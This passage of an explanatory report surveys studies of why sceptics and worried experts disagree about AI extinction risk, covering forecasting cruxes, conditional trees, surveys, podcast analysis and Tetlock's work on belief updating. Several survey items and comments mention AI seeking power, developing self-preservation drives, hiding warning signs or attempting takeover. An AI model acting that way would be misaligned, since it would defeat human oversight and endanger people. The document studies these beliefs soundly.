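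None of these questions came close to settling the matter for anyone. People differed in which question they found most useful, so the researchers also looked at each person's best question. Its median value was 5.3% of the oracle's in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Even after learning the answer to their best question, most people would expect to remain about as uncertain as before.

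### Why the METR question might bring people closer

A question can matter a lot to two people without reducing their disagreement. The researchers therefore paired every sceptic with every worried participant, which gave 121 pairs, and looked for the question that would most reduce each pair's disagreement. One of the two versions of the METR question came first for 49 pairs, while the next-best question came first for only seven.

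The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. But the researchers' best-known result comes from two people with rather different numbers, whom they chose because the question would narrow their gap by the median amount:

| | Present risk estimate | Chance of the finding | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
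| Blake, a sceptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, a worried participant | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael's and Blake's estimates are 22.7 percentage points apart. If the finding appears, Yael will become more worried and Blake's estimate will hardly change, so the gap will grow to about 30 points. If it doesn't appear, the gap will shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the finding into a single figure of 22% and calculated that the gap would shrink to 21.5 points on average. They used a logarithmic measure of disagreement, whereas a simple weighted average gives 21.7.

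On Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap doesn't shrink at all:

0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7.

This follows from the averaging rule. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, and Blake barely moves. The gap is expected to shrink only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's lower probability of the finding. If Blake is right, 2030 will probably pass without it, and Yael will be a little less worried.

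So the question would reduce disagreement mostly by reassuring the worried group when nothing happened. The researchers stress that the two sides wouldn't meet in the middle. The effect varied a lot between pairs. For Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a worried participant at 30%, the question would remove about 23% of the disagreement. For a few pairs, it would increase the disagreement, because some worried participants would find it reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem.

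The other crux that stood out for narrowing the gap was whether the computing power needed for the best results in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone thought this would be a bad sign, because such a sudden drop would probably mean AI had found ways to improve itself.

### Why each side trusted its own people

For both groups, the strongest crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. One explanation is that participants would treat such a change as evidence, because if careful people whose judgement they trust became much more worried about AI, those people would probably have learned something worrying. Another is that participants may want to agree with their group, whatever the evidence.

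Rosenberg and colleagues think the first is more likely but say they couldn't separate the two. The median sceptic would move only to 1% if the median superforecaster moved to 5% or more, which doesn't look like simply copying the group. But one sceptic doubled a forecast during the study because most other people's were higher, and cited the wisdom of crowds. That could be a sensible use of other people's knowledge or a dislike of standing out.

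The superforecasters' question is also partly circular, because nine of the 11 sceptics belonged to the group whose median it concerns. To some extent, they were predicting whether they would become more worried if a group that included them did.

A further question could help separate the explanations: "Suppose your peers have changed their minds, but you have read their reasons and find them weak. What would you believe?" People who care about their peers' evidence should move much less than they would without having read the reasons, while people who mainly want to agree with the group should move about as much. The test would be imperfect because some people would still defer to their peers' judgement for good reasons.

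Trust was uneven between the camps. The worried group would learn something from superforecasters changing their minds (0.43% of the oracle's value), but the median sceptic would learn nothing from the five AI safety researchers changing theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimate. Gus, one of the sceptics, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him. If their arguments didn't convince him in 2023, he saw no reason to be swayed just because they later agreed with him.

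This made the question about the researchers the one expected to push the groups furthest apart. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.0000001%, gave a 1% chance and wouldn't change that estimate either way. By the study's calculation, the gap between Riley and Claire would grow from 30 points to about 33. As with Blake and Yael, the expected change comes from giving weight to the sceptic's lower probability. If Claire is right, the researchers will probably stay worried and Riley will become more worried.

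### Questions that made no difference

The six questions with no value for the median person in either group included the ones about near-term US growth and published examples of instrumental convergence. The other four asked whether, by 2030:

- AI would write at least five published review articles and five apps that reached Apple's top ten, without human help
- the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release
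- at least 40% of a panel of biologists and other scientists would agree that most intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation
- one of the main US political camps would be at least twice as likely as the other to call AI a top priority

The two groups still gave very different forecasts on some of these questions. The median forecast for the chance of compulsory testing was 80% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics. If the groups had argued about this for weeks, one side might have persuaded the other without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

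The sceptics weren't generally doubtful about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave AI a 70% chance of reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs before 2030, compared with the worried group's median of 65%. The sceptics also gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the worried group's 10%. Neither event would have changed the median sceptic's estimate of the risk.

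The question about growth up to 2070 asked whether world output would ever rise in one year to at least 15% above its previous record. The worried group's probabilities ranged from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the ranges didn't overlap. It was also the worried group's most valuable question, at 8.9% of the oracle's value. But the participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Within the worried group, five expected a higher risk and six a lower one.

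As with US growth, a boom could be a sign of either dangerous power or good control. Much of the public argument about AI and growth is over whether a boom will happen, but these answers suggest it would be at least as useful to discuss whether one would be a good sign.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that the two sides simply hadn't understood each other. The 2023 study tested this by giving them much more time together and then asking them to list the best arguments on each side. The lists matched fairly well. Both groups' accounts of the sceptics' case included the points that many unlikely things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone would be difficult. Both groups mentioned rapid progress and the difficulty of controlling AI when they made the case for worry.

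The researchers call this "moderate" evidence against the misunderstanding theory in one part of their report and "strong" evidence in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they compared the lists themselves and didn't run an ideological Turing test. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The lists differed in one way, with sceptics much more likely to mention that a very dangerous possibility deserves caution even if it is improbable. The researchers also admit that a person can summarise an argument well without fully grasping why anyone finds it convincing.

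The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but their differences on any single question accounted for no more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Several events together might account for more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. They also couldn't simply add up the effects of the separate questions, because the events would probably tend to happen together. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of.

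Different expectations about the more distant future are a better-supported explanation for the disagreement. Both groups thought that "powerful AI", which would outperform human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields, would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

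In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Many important tasks might still need people even after AI had mastered most mental work, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, and the worried group gave it 4%.

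The researchers also asked about a set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Worried median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

On the last row, the groups are only ten points apart. The researchers take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about whether AI will cause great harm than about when. But the groups may have been worried about different harms. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 (AI kills everyone deliberately, by accident, or because people misuse it) add up to about 0.05%, which is less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. The worried group's add up to 15.5%. For this century, the sceptics mostly worried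 about AI making people miserable, while the other group was much more worried about AI killing people. The survey doesn't show whether their fears about the period after 2100 are more alike.

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagree about how to think about the future in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated theories about it are usually wrong. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. They also argued that a less intelligent species can't expect to do well beside a more intelligent one, since many large animals died out when humans spread around the world.

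Teshi, a worried participant, noticed that both sides were multiplying probabilities but starting from opposite assumptions. Suppose there are five conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires all five will put the risk at 33%, while someone who thinks *survival* requires all five will put it at 67%. They could agree on every number and still disagree about the risk, because they have different ideas of what happens by default.

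This explanation is plausible and fits the groups' distrust of each other's experts. But the evidence for it is mostly quotations, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's general outlook. It is also easy to fall back on when the other explanations don't account for everything. A better test would be to ask the same people about an unrelated subject with a similar mix of theory and historical evidence. If they split into the same groups, that would be good evidence that the disagreement goes beyond AI.

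### How reliable are the results?

Each group had only 11 people, so a couple of unusual participants could have changed the rankings. The researchers checked this by *bootstrapping*. They drew 11 people at random from a group, returning each one before the next draw, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. They did this many times and ranked the questions again each time.

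In the worried group, the question about growth up to 2070 ranked above nearly every other question in all of these samples, and the question about AI safety researchers did almost as well. The sceptics' rankings were less stable. Their top question, about superforecasters, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples. Their sixth, about whether the government would adopt at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, ranked above the seventh only about half the time, and the order further down was mostly noise.

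Bootstrapping only shows how the results might vary among groups like these. It can't correct for how the organisers chose the 22 people. They picked people who disagreed strongly, and often chose members of the worried group because the funder's staff knew them or their work. The results are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers or superforecasters in general would say.

The researchers also threw out 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they contradicted each other. They may have missed other errors, because they had calculated what people would believe if an event failed to happen, and a contradiction showed up only when the calculation gave an impossible result, such as a negative probability.

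It is also unclear how good anyone is at this kind of forecasting. Most research on forecasters' accuracy covers political questions up to two years ahead, and there is little evidence about conditional forecasts of any kind. Many participants said their numbers were highly speculative.

The answers to the question about "escalating warning shots" give the clearest reason for caution. The worried group's median estimate of the risk after two AI disasters of increasing size was 37% in the quick version but 17% in the longer one.

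Part of the difference may come from criteria the organisers added for the longer version. The disasters had to involve AI acting on its own or be impossible without major advances in AI. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to make a much deadlier biological weapon would count, but attacks by the drones already in use in Ukraine would not. The organisers also explained that a fall in a company's share price was not "damage".

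Both versions were vague about the disasters, which could kill first 10,000 people and then 100,000, or kill nobody and cause first $1 billion and then $10 billion in damage. One worried participant answering the longer version would have put the risk at 90% after such events, and another would have put it at 6%. When answers are this far apart, a few people changing their minds can move the median a lot.

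The question's ranking alone would have suggested that the two versions gave the same result. The question's median value to the worried group was 0.18% of the oracle's in the short version and 0.22% in the long one. These figures are close because value of information measures how far a belief would move but not in which direction.

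## What do other studies show about where AI stakeholders disagree?

Outside the 2023 collaboration, researchers have interviewed experts one at a time, surveyed people who work on machine learning, and used language models to analyse years of recorded conversations.

### Building a tree of questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed each of their 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour to build a *conditional tree*, which starts from a person's current estimate of a risk and branches according to whether some event happens. Each branch may split again at a later event, and every final branch ends in a new estimate. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

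The interviewer asked for a current estimate of the risk, then for events by about 2030 that would strongly signal greater danger. The interviewee picked one and said how high the risk would be if it happened. They then looked for a stronger sign at a later date, and usually a third one after that. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, sometimes assuming the earlier ones had happened, so that people wouldn't name only unlikely red flags. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most informative questions.

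Interviewees could leave the resolution criteria to a team of question writers. One expert imagined AI in effect blacklisting many people from some important part of public life, followed by an inadequate response. The team turned this scenario into a list of thresholds for 2030. For example, it would be enough if AI systems in one country kept 1% of the population from their money for a year, or 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

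The thresholds make the question easier to settle, but they leave out the inadequate response and may count unremarkable cases. The researchers mention, for scale, that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime. If banks handed such decisions to AI and the freezes lasted long enough, the answer could be "yes" even if nothing happened that the expert would have found alarming.

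The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to forecast carefully. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each to find the most promising. Five of the researchers' teammates and collaborators stood in for the worried experts, but they were poor substitutes on the 2030 questions. As a check, the researchers had randomly kept one of the questions that both groups put in the bottom half, which was about AI spending over $1 million a year on its own purchases. The real experts later ranked it second of seven, so the screening probably removed other questions they would have found useful.

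### Which questions came out best

The eight superforecasters and 11 worried experts then gave more careful forecasts on the remaining questions. These are the average scores, as percentages of the value of an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause extinction:

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and a panel thinks the world's response has not reduced the danger | 6.34% | not asked |
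| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| A panel agrees by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will become feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
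| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to make AI do what people intend, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that reliably does what people intend exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (a popular question from a forecasting platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The sceptics seemed to learn most from whether AI had harmed people, and the worried experts from whether anyone had learned to control it. But only four to eight people in each group answered each question, and no difference between questions was statistically significant. The 2023 collaboration found much the same, but this is weak confirmation because all eight superforecasters had taken part in it and the researchers drew the experts from its list of candidates.

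One difference did pass a statistical test. The worried experts' questions about 2040 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, against 0.63% for their questions about 2030. The sceptics' scores hardly differed between the two periods. So the worried experts expect to learn the most from later events, which may come too late to serve as warnings.

If no controllable AGI existed by 2070, the worried experts' estimates would rise by about half on average, while the sceptics' would fall by about a fifth. The researchers suggest that the sceptics took this outcome to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. Asking separately about "no AGI" and "only uncontrolled AGI" might reveal less disagreement between the groups.

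A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that the experts thought extinction so much more likely after a warning shot, since such an event might frighten governments into acting. The reader added that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at not giving warnings. If so, the absence of a warning shot by 2030 should reassure people less than it otherwise would.

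### Were the questions better than popular ones?

McCaslin and colleagues checked whether interviewing experts and writing questions was worth the considerable work. They had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets, the same way as the interview-based questions. Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten. For questions about 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was 11, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

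Much of the advantage comes from a few high answers. Answers to the question about AI shutting people out of public life averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster gave about 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that answer would reduce the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold.

The answer makes sense. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave the event a 0.5% chance, and would raise the risk to 10% if it happened. The possibility of the event therefore contributes 0.005 × 10%, or 0.05 percentage points, which is half of the person's total risk. If 2030 passed without the event, the estimate should fall by half, to about 0.05%. An event with a 0.5% chance can therefore be a strong crux as well as a red flag, if enough of the person's worry depends on it.

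Popularity is also an easy standard to beat, because people are drawn to questions that are interesting in themselves. Only the sceptics rated the full set. The worried experts saw two of the platform questions and ranked the one about machines matching human intelligence third of 13.

The interviews covered subjects that the platforms had neglected. The researchers classified 20% of the interview-based questions as being about harm from AI, compared with 7% of the platforms' AI questions. One of the researchers also compared 31 of the experts' ideas about controlling AI with the platforms' questions, and found that existing questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the ideas.

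### What the sceptics' tree looks like

In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered four of their best questions together. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers and the risk of extinction given each one. The 2023 collaboration had asked about only one event at a time.

A smaller tree with two of the questions starts from an average risk of 0.94%:

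- A panel agrees by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will become feasible (about 39%).
  - AI then kills over a million people by 2050 and the response fails (2.8%). The risk rises to 6.2%.
  - AI does not do this (about 36%).
- The panel does not agree (about 61%).
  - AI still kills over a million people and the response fails (about 3%).
  - Neither event happens (about 58%). The risk falls to about 0.5%.

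The 2.8% and the risk estimates come from the tree. The other probabilities are approximate because they come from the earlier survey of nearly the same people. The averaging rule then implies an average risk of a little over 1% across the two middle branches.

If all four bad events happened, the sceptics' average would rise 10.7-fold to about 10%, still below the worried experts' present average of 17%. The worried experts' average would fall to about 10% if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050. But the sceptics' average would reach 10% only if such a shutdown did happen, so the two groups could not both reach 10% in the same future.

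Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers can't tell whether the increases came from events in the intervening months or from thinking through 16 scenarios, which would mean that building a tree changes the beliefs it is supposed to record.

### Does knowing more about AI safety make people worry?

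Most of the people in these studies had already thought a great deal about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, many of whom had thought less about it. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. People with strong views on safety may have been more likely to reply.

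Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements. Forty-seven per cent said they knew the alignment problem at least fairly well. Only 23% said the same of *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), and 21% of instrumental convergence. The 21% excludes people who knew a little about instrumental convergence, so the abstract understates awareness when it says that only 21% "had heard of" it.

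Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it, so neither answer alone shows how worried they are.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who were less familiar with AI safety ideas were more likely to hold the first view. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

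Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But worry could also lead people to read about safety, or working in AI safety could make people both more worried and more familiar with its terms. The 15% is also only three or four people. The published averages suggest that the sample included just seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed that people could always turn AI off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out raises the share who agreed among those who knew it to about 22% and narrows the gap from 26 points to about 19.

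The correlations are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also have the idea without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

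Field also ran an experiment that could have separated cause from correlation. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated them again. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading for a few minutes also teaches people much less than studying a subject does.

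The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the subject for much longer and hardly changed their estimates. But the organisers had picked them partly because their estimates were low, and there was no comparison group. A convincing experiment would randomly assign half of several hundred machine-learning researchers to a proper course on AI safety, and ask all of them for their forecasts before and after.

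### What the podcast guests disagree about

Surveys only reveal disagreements that someone thought to ask about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews have featured many well-known people in AI. They wanted to find where optimists' and pessimists' reasoning first diverges.

Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, listed the conclusions and worked out the premises behind them, including ones the guest left unstated. The models then sorted the premises into five types:

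- factual (what is or was the case)
- forecast (what will happen)
- causal (what leads to what)
- evaluative (what is good or bad)
- definitional (what a term means)

For existential risk, this gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared nearly every possible pair, even if the two speakers had never met, and labeled 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They then searched each pair for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

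One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep superintelligent AI under control permanently. The models found seven disagreements, which came down to three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could stop bad ones
- whether people's past success in countering new dangers is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance

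Overall, the root disagreements about existential risk were of these types:

| Type | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest were about definitions. The guests talked a lot about present and past facts but disagreed about them relatively little. This may help explain why forecasts of single events by 2030 accounted for so little of the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration. People will eventually know whether a forecast for 2030 was right, but they can still disagree about what the event will cause.

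The roots are promising candidates for cruxes, but nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy whether settling any of them would change his mind. Some would also be much easier to settle than others, since researchers can observe whether AI improves gradually but can't safely find out whether humanity would recover from an attempted AI takeover.

The apparent agreement about values is less certain. Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but neither man's extracted reasoning contains any evaluative premises. People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much risk of it is worth taking for the benefits of AI. A podcast guest arguing about whether the risk is real may never address that question.

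### How far can the machine coding be trusted?

Koçak and colleagues had two language models extract chains of reasoning separately, then had a third compare their answers and make the final decision. To check the results, two doctoral students extracted the reasoning from 30 summaries themselves before looking at the models' version. They fully accepted 196 of the models' 200 chains and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, so the system seems to have improved.

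This is reassuring about one step, but the students worked from summaries that language models had written, so they would not have noticed if a summary had left out part of the interview. Accepting a plausible answer is also easier than producing it independently. The students checked the premises, but the main result depends on the disagreements that the models later found between those premises.

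The evidence for those later steps is how often the models agreed with each other. In the debate about existential risk, both models found the same conflict 74% of the time, but they traced it to exactly the same premises only 60% of the time. When their findings matched, they gave the disagreement the same type 85% of the time. Together, these figures mean the two models independently found the same disagreement and labelled it the same way between half and two-thirds of the time. Both models could also have made the same mistake when they agreed.

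If the models confused forecasts with causal claims, it would matter less than if they confused either with factual claims, because forecasts and causal claims would still make up about two-thirds of the roots. The boundary with factual claims is blurry. For example, the models labelled the dispute about humanity's past success "factual", although LeCun and Yampolskiy seem to disagree less about what happened than about whether it will happen again. Relabelling such cases would shrink the factual share and strengthen the main result, but errors in the other direction would weaken it. The simplest check would be to have people label a few hundred of the disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

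The podcast is also a narrow source, because its host chooses the guests and they tend to talk about technology. Koçak and colleagues accounted for each conclusion appearing in many pairs, but they resampled conclusions rather than people. A guest who reached many conclusions counts for more than one who reached few, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

### What two opposing camps agreed on

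In April 2025, two groups of authors published very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI could automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual changes like those that followed earlier inventions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the second group explained why a "middle ground" between the two was hard to find.

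That November, authors from both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal tool unless a strong form of AGI arrived. They also expected AI to reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, by about 2028, but to still fail at some routine real-world tasks and be too unreliable for high-stakes uses until at least 2029.

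This helps anyone designing cruxes see which events won't separate the two camps. If both expect AI to reach the top benchmark scores by 2028, neither should change its mind much when that happens. A better question is whether progress will speed up as AI takes over more of AI research, since one camp expects this and the other doubts it. An AI that reliably handled many kinds of routine work before 2029 would surprise both camps, and they could say in advance what they would conclude from it.

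A joint statement is weaker evidence of agreement than separate forecasts. Five people had to agree on the wording, and someone who sees a 60% chance and someone who sees a 95% chance could both sign "likely by 2028". The agreement also applies only to the period before strong AGI and doesn't settle how long that period will last.

### Who has hardly been asked?

Nearly everything known about cruxes for AI risk comes from superforecasters and from experts who were already worried about AI. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, of whom 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. Experts who build AI and doubt that it is dangerous are therefore largely missing from this research. Field surveyed more of them but didn't ask what would change their minds.

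Staff at AI companies are almost as scarce. Field's figures suggest that about 14 respondents worked in industry, but it is unclear how many worked at the companies building the most capable models. Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI appear in the podcast transcripts, but they were speaking in public and chose what to discuss. In an anonymous survey, an employee might name a very different crux, such as an internal test result.

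None of these studies reports what evidence would change the minds of officials as a group, although officials would have to act on a warning. Researchers could ask them which finding would justify emergency powers, who would have to confirm it, and how quickly they could respond. The answers might show that a minister would give little weight to a report that alarmed every AI researcher until an intelligence agency had repeated it.

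Researchers have also rarely asked campaigners and members of the public whom AI will affect what would change their minds. A poll can show how many people are worried about AI, but that doesn't show what would make them more or less worried. People may also have different ultimate questions. Someone whose job is at risk may care more about wages than about extinction in 2100, and a parent may care most about a child's attachment to a chatbot.

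The podcast debates suggest that a questionnaire about extinction would be a poor fit for these people. In the debate about jobs, Koçak and colleagues found that almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, so a survey could ask which employment figures would change people's minds. In the debate about relationships, disagreements over values and definitions seemed to play a larger part, though that debate was too small to be sure. No forecast will settle whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship, so on that question a survey should ask about people's values directly.

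## Do people change their minds when their stated conditions are met?

In most of the conditional forecasts in the last few sections, people said what they would believe after a future event. To find out whether their beliefs change as they said, a researcher has to wait for the event and ask them again. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the 2023 collaboration, began doing this with political experts in the 1980s.

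### Reputational bets

Tetlock asked each expert how confident she was in her own theory of a subject such as Soviet politics. He also asked how probable various outcomes were if her theory was right, and how probable they were if the leading rival theory was right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio for each outcome. Once the outcome was known, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident she should now be in her theory, and ask how confident she actually was.

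Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory. She gives an outcome a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival is right. If the outcome occurs, her confidence should fall to

0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that experts who lost these bets changed their views less than their own answers required. He calls experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes who lost moved about three-fifths of the required distance, while hedgehogs who lost moved only about a fifth. In the example, a fox would end up at about 54% and a hedgehog at about 65%. Experts who won their bets were much more willing to follow Bayes' rule.

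Some of the shortfall could have an innocent explanation, since the experts had learned much besides the one outcome and may have misjudged what the rival theory implied. But such mistakes should make people change their views too much about as often as too little, and should affect winners as much as losers.

CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm, notes in its summary of the book that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. If that is also true of media coverage of AI, the experts the public hears from most often may be the least likely to change their minds.

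### When an excuse is a good one

Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts who had been wrong defended their theories, and how well the defences protected their confidence. Across his work, the main defences were:

- The forecast depended on a condition that never came about.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The predicted outcome almost happened.
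- It will still happen, only later.
- Politics is too chancy for one outcome to prove much.
- It was the right mistake to make.

The Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007) summarizes a talk in which Tetlock described watching advisers on both left and right explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union. He later heard experts on the Iraq War do the same. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" because people drew the same lesson whatever happened.

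Each defence is sometimes fair. The first is the easiest to accept, since P(U|C) applies only if C happens. The claim of being wrong only about timing is harder to judge, but a calculation helps.

Suppose a researcher is 50% confident in a theory on which AI has a 60% chance of causing a large disaster by 2030, and a further 25% chance of causing the first one in the decade after that. On the rival theory, the chance by 2030 is only 10%. If 2030 passes without a disaster, her confidence should fall to

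0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%.

Her theory always allowed for a later disaster, and the calculation already accounts for this by treating a quiet 2030 as 40% likely on her theory rather than impossible. If she also cites timing as a reason to stay at 50%, she is counting the same point twice.

Being almost right can also be evidence. In 1995, Quebec's separatists lost their referendum by about one percentage point. A result that close is more likely if separatism is strong than if it is weak, so an expert who had predicted that Quebec would vote to leave Canada could fairly point to it. By the same reasoning, an expert who had predicted an easy win for staying should admit to having been almost wrong. In Tetlock's studies, experts whose predictions had failed were much keener on such arguments than those whose predictions had come true.

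The "right mistake" defence replaces a question about a belief with one about a decision. Someone who overestimated a danger may have been wise to prepare for it, but that is no reason to keep believing the old estimate.

### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have tried to prevent excuses by agreeing in advance on what the results would mean. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025) tested two leading theories against each other.

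Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of interconnected activity, mainly at the back of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory associates it with the broadcast of information across large parts of the brain, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* explains. Supporters of both theories worked with a neutral team to design the experiment and register their predictions. The researchers then showed clearly visible images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity.

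| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image is visible | Largely confirmed |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised during that time | Not found |
| Global workspace | Frontal areas carry information about what the person sees | Confirmed for some features only |
| Global workspace | Frontal areas show a new burst of activity when the image disappears | Mostly not found |

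Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of each emphasised the predictions that succeeded and blamed the failures partly on limits of the experiment. The wider argument became more hostile. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, the year the first results came out, when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

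One supporter of that theory, Christof Koch, did concede a bet in 2023. He had wagered the philosopher David Chalmers some wine in 1998 that scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. But the bet was about the progress of the whole field, so losing it didn't require Koch to give up his theory.

The advance agreement still led the main supporters of both theories, Dehaene, Tononi and Koch, to co-author Ferrante and colleagues' paper, which reported results that counted against their theories. But they had not agreed on how much each failed prediction should lower their confidence. Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative framework for testing theories, and update conditions could provide part of one. For example, a supporter could have said beforehand that a lack of synchronisation would lower his confidence in his theory from 80% to 60%.

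The project also took seven years. The team, called the Cogitate Consortium, traces it from a meeting in Seattle in March 2018 to publication in April 2025. In an article by Dueweke for the Allen Institute, Koch calls such collaborations powerful but says researchers seldom use them because they are so challenging. A seven-year study of a particular AI model would end long after companies had replaced it.

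### Changes that nobody had listed

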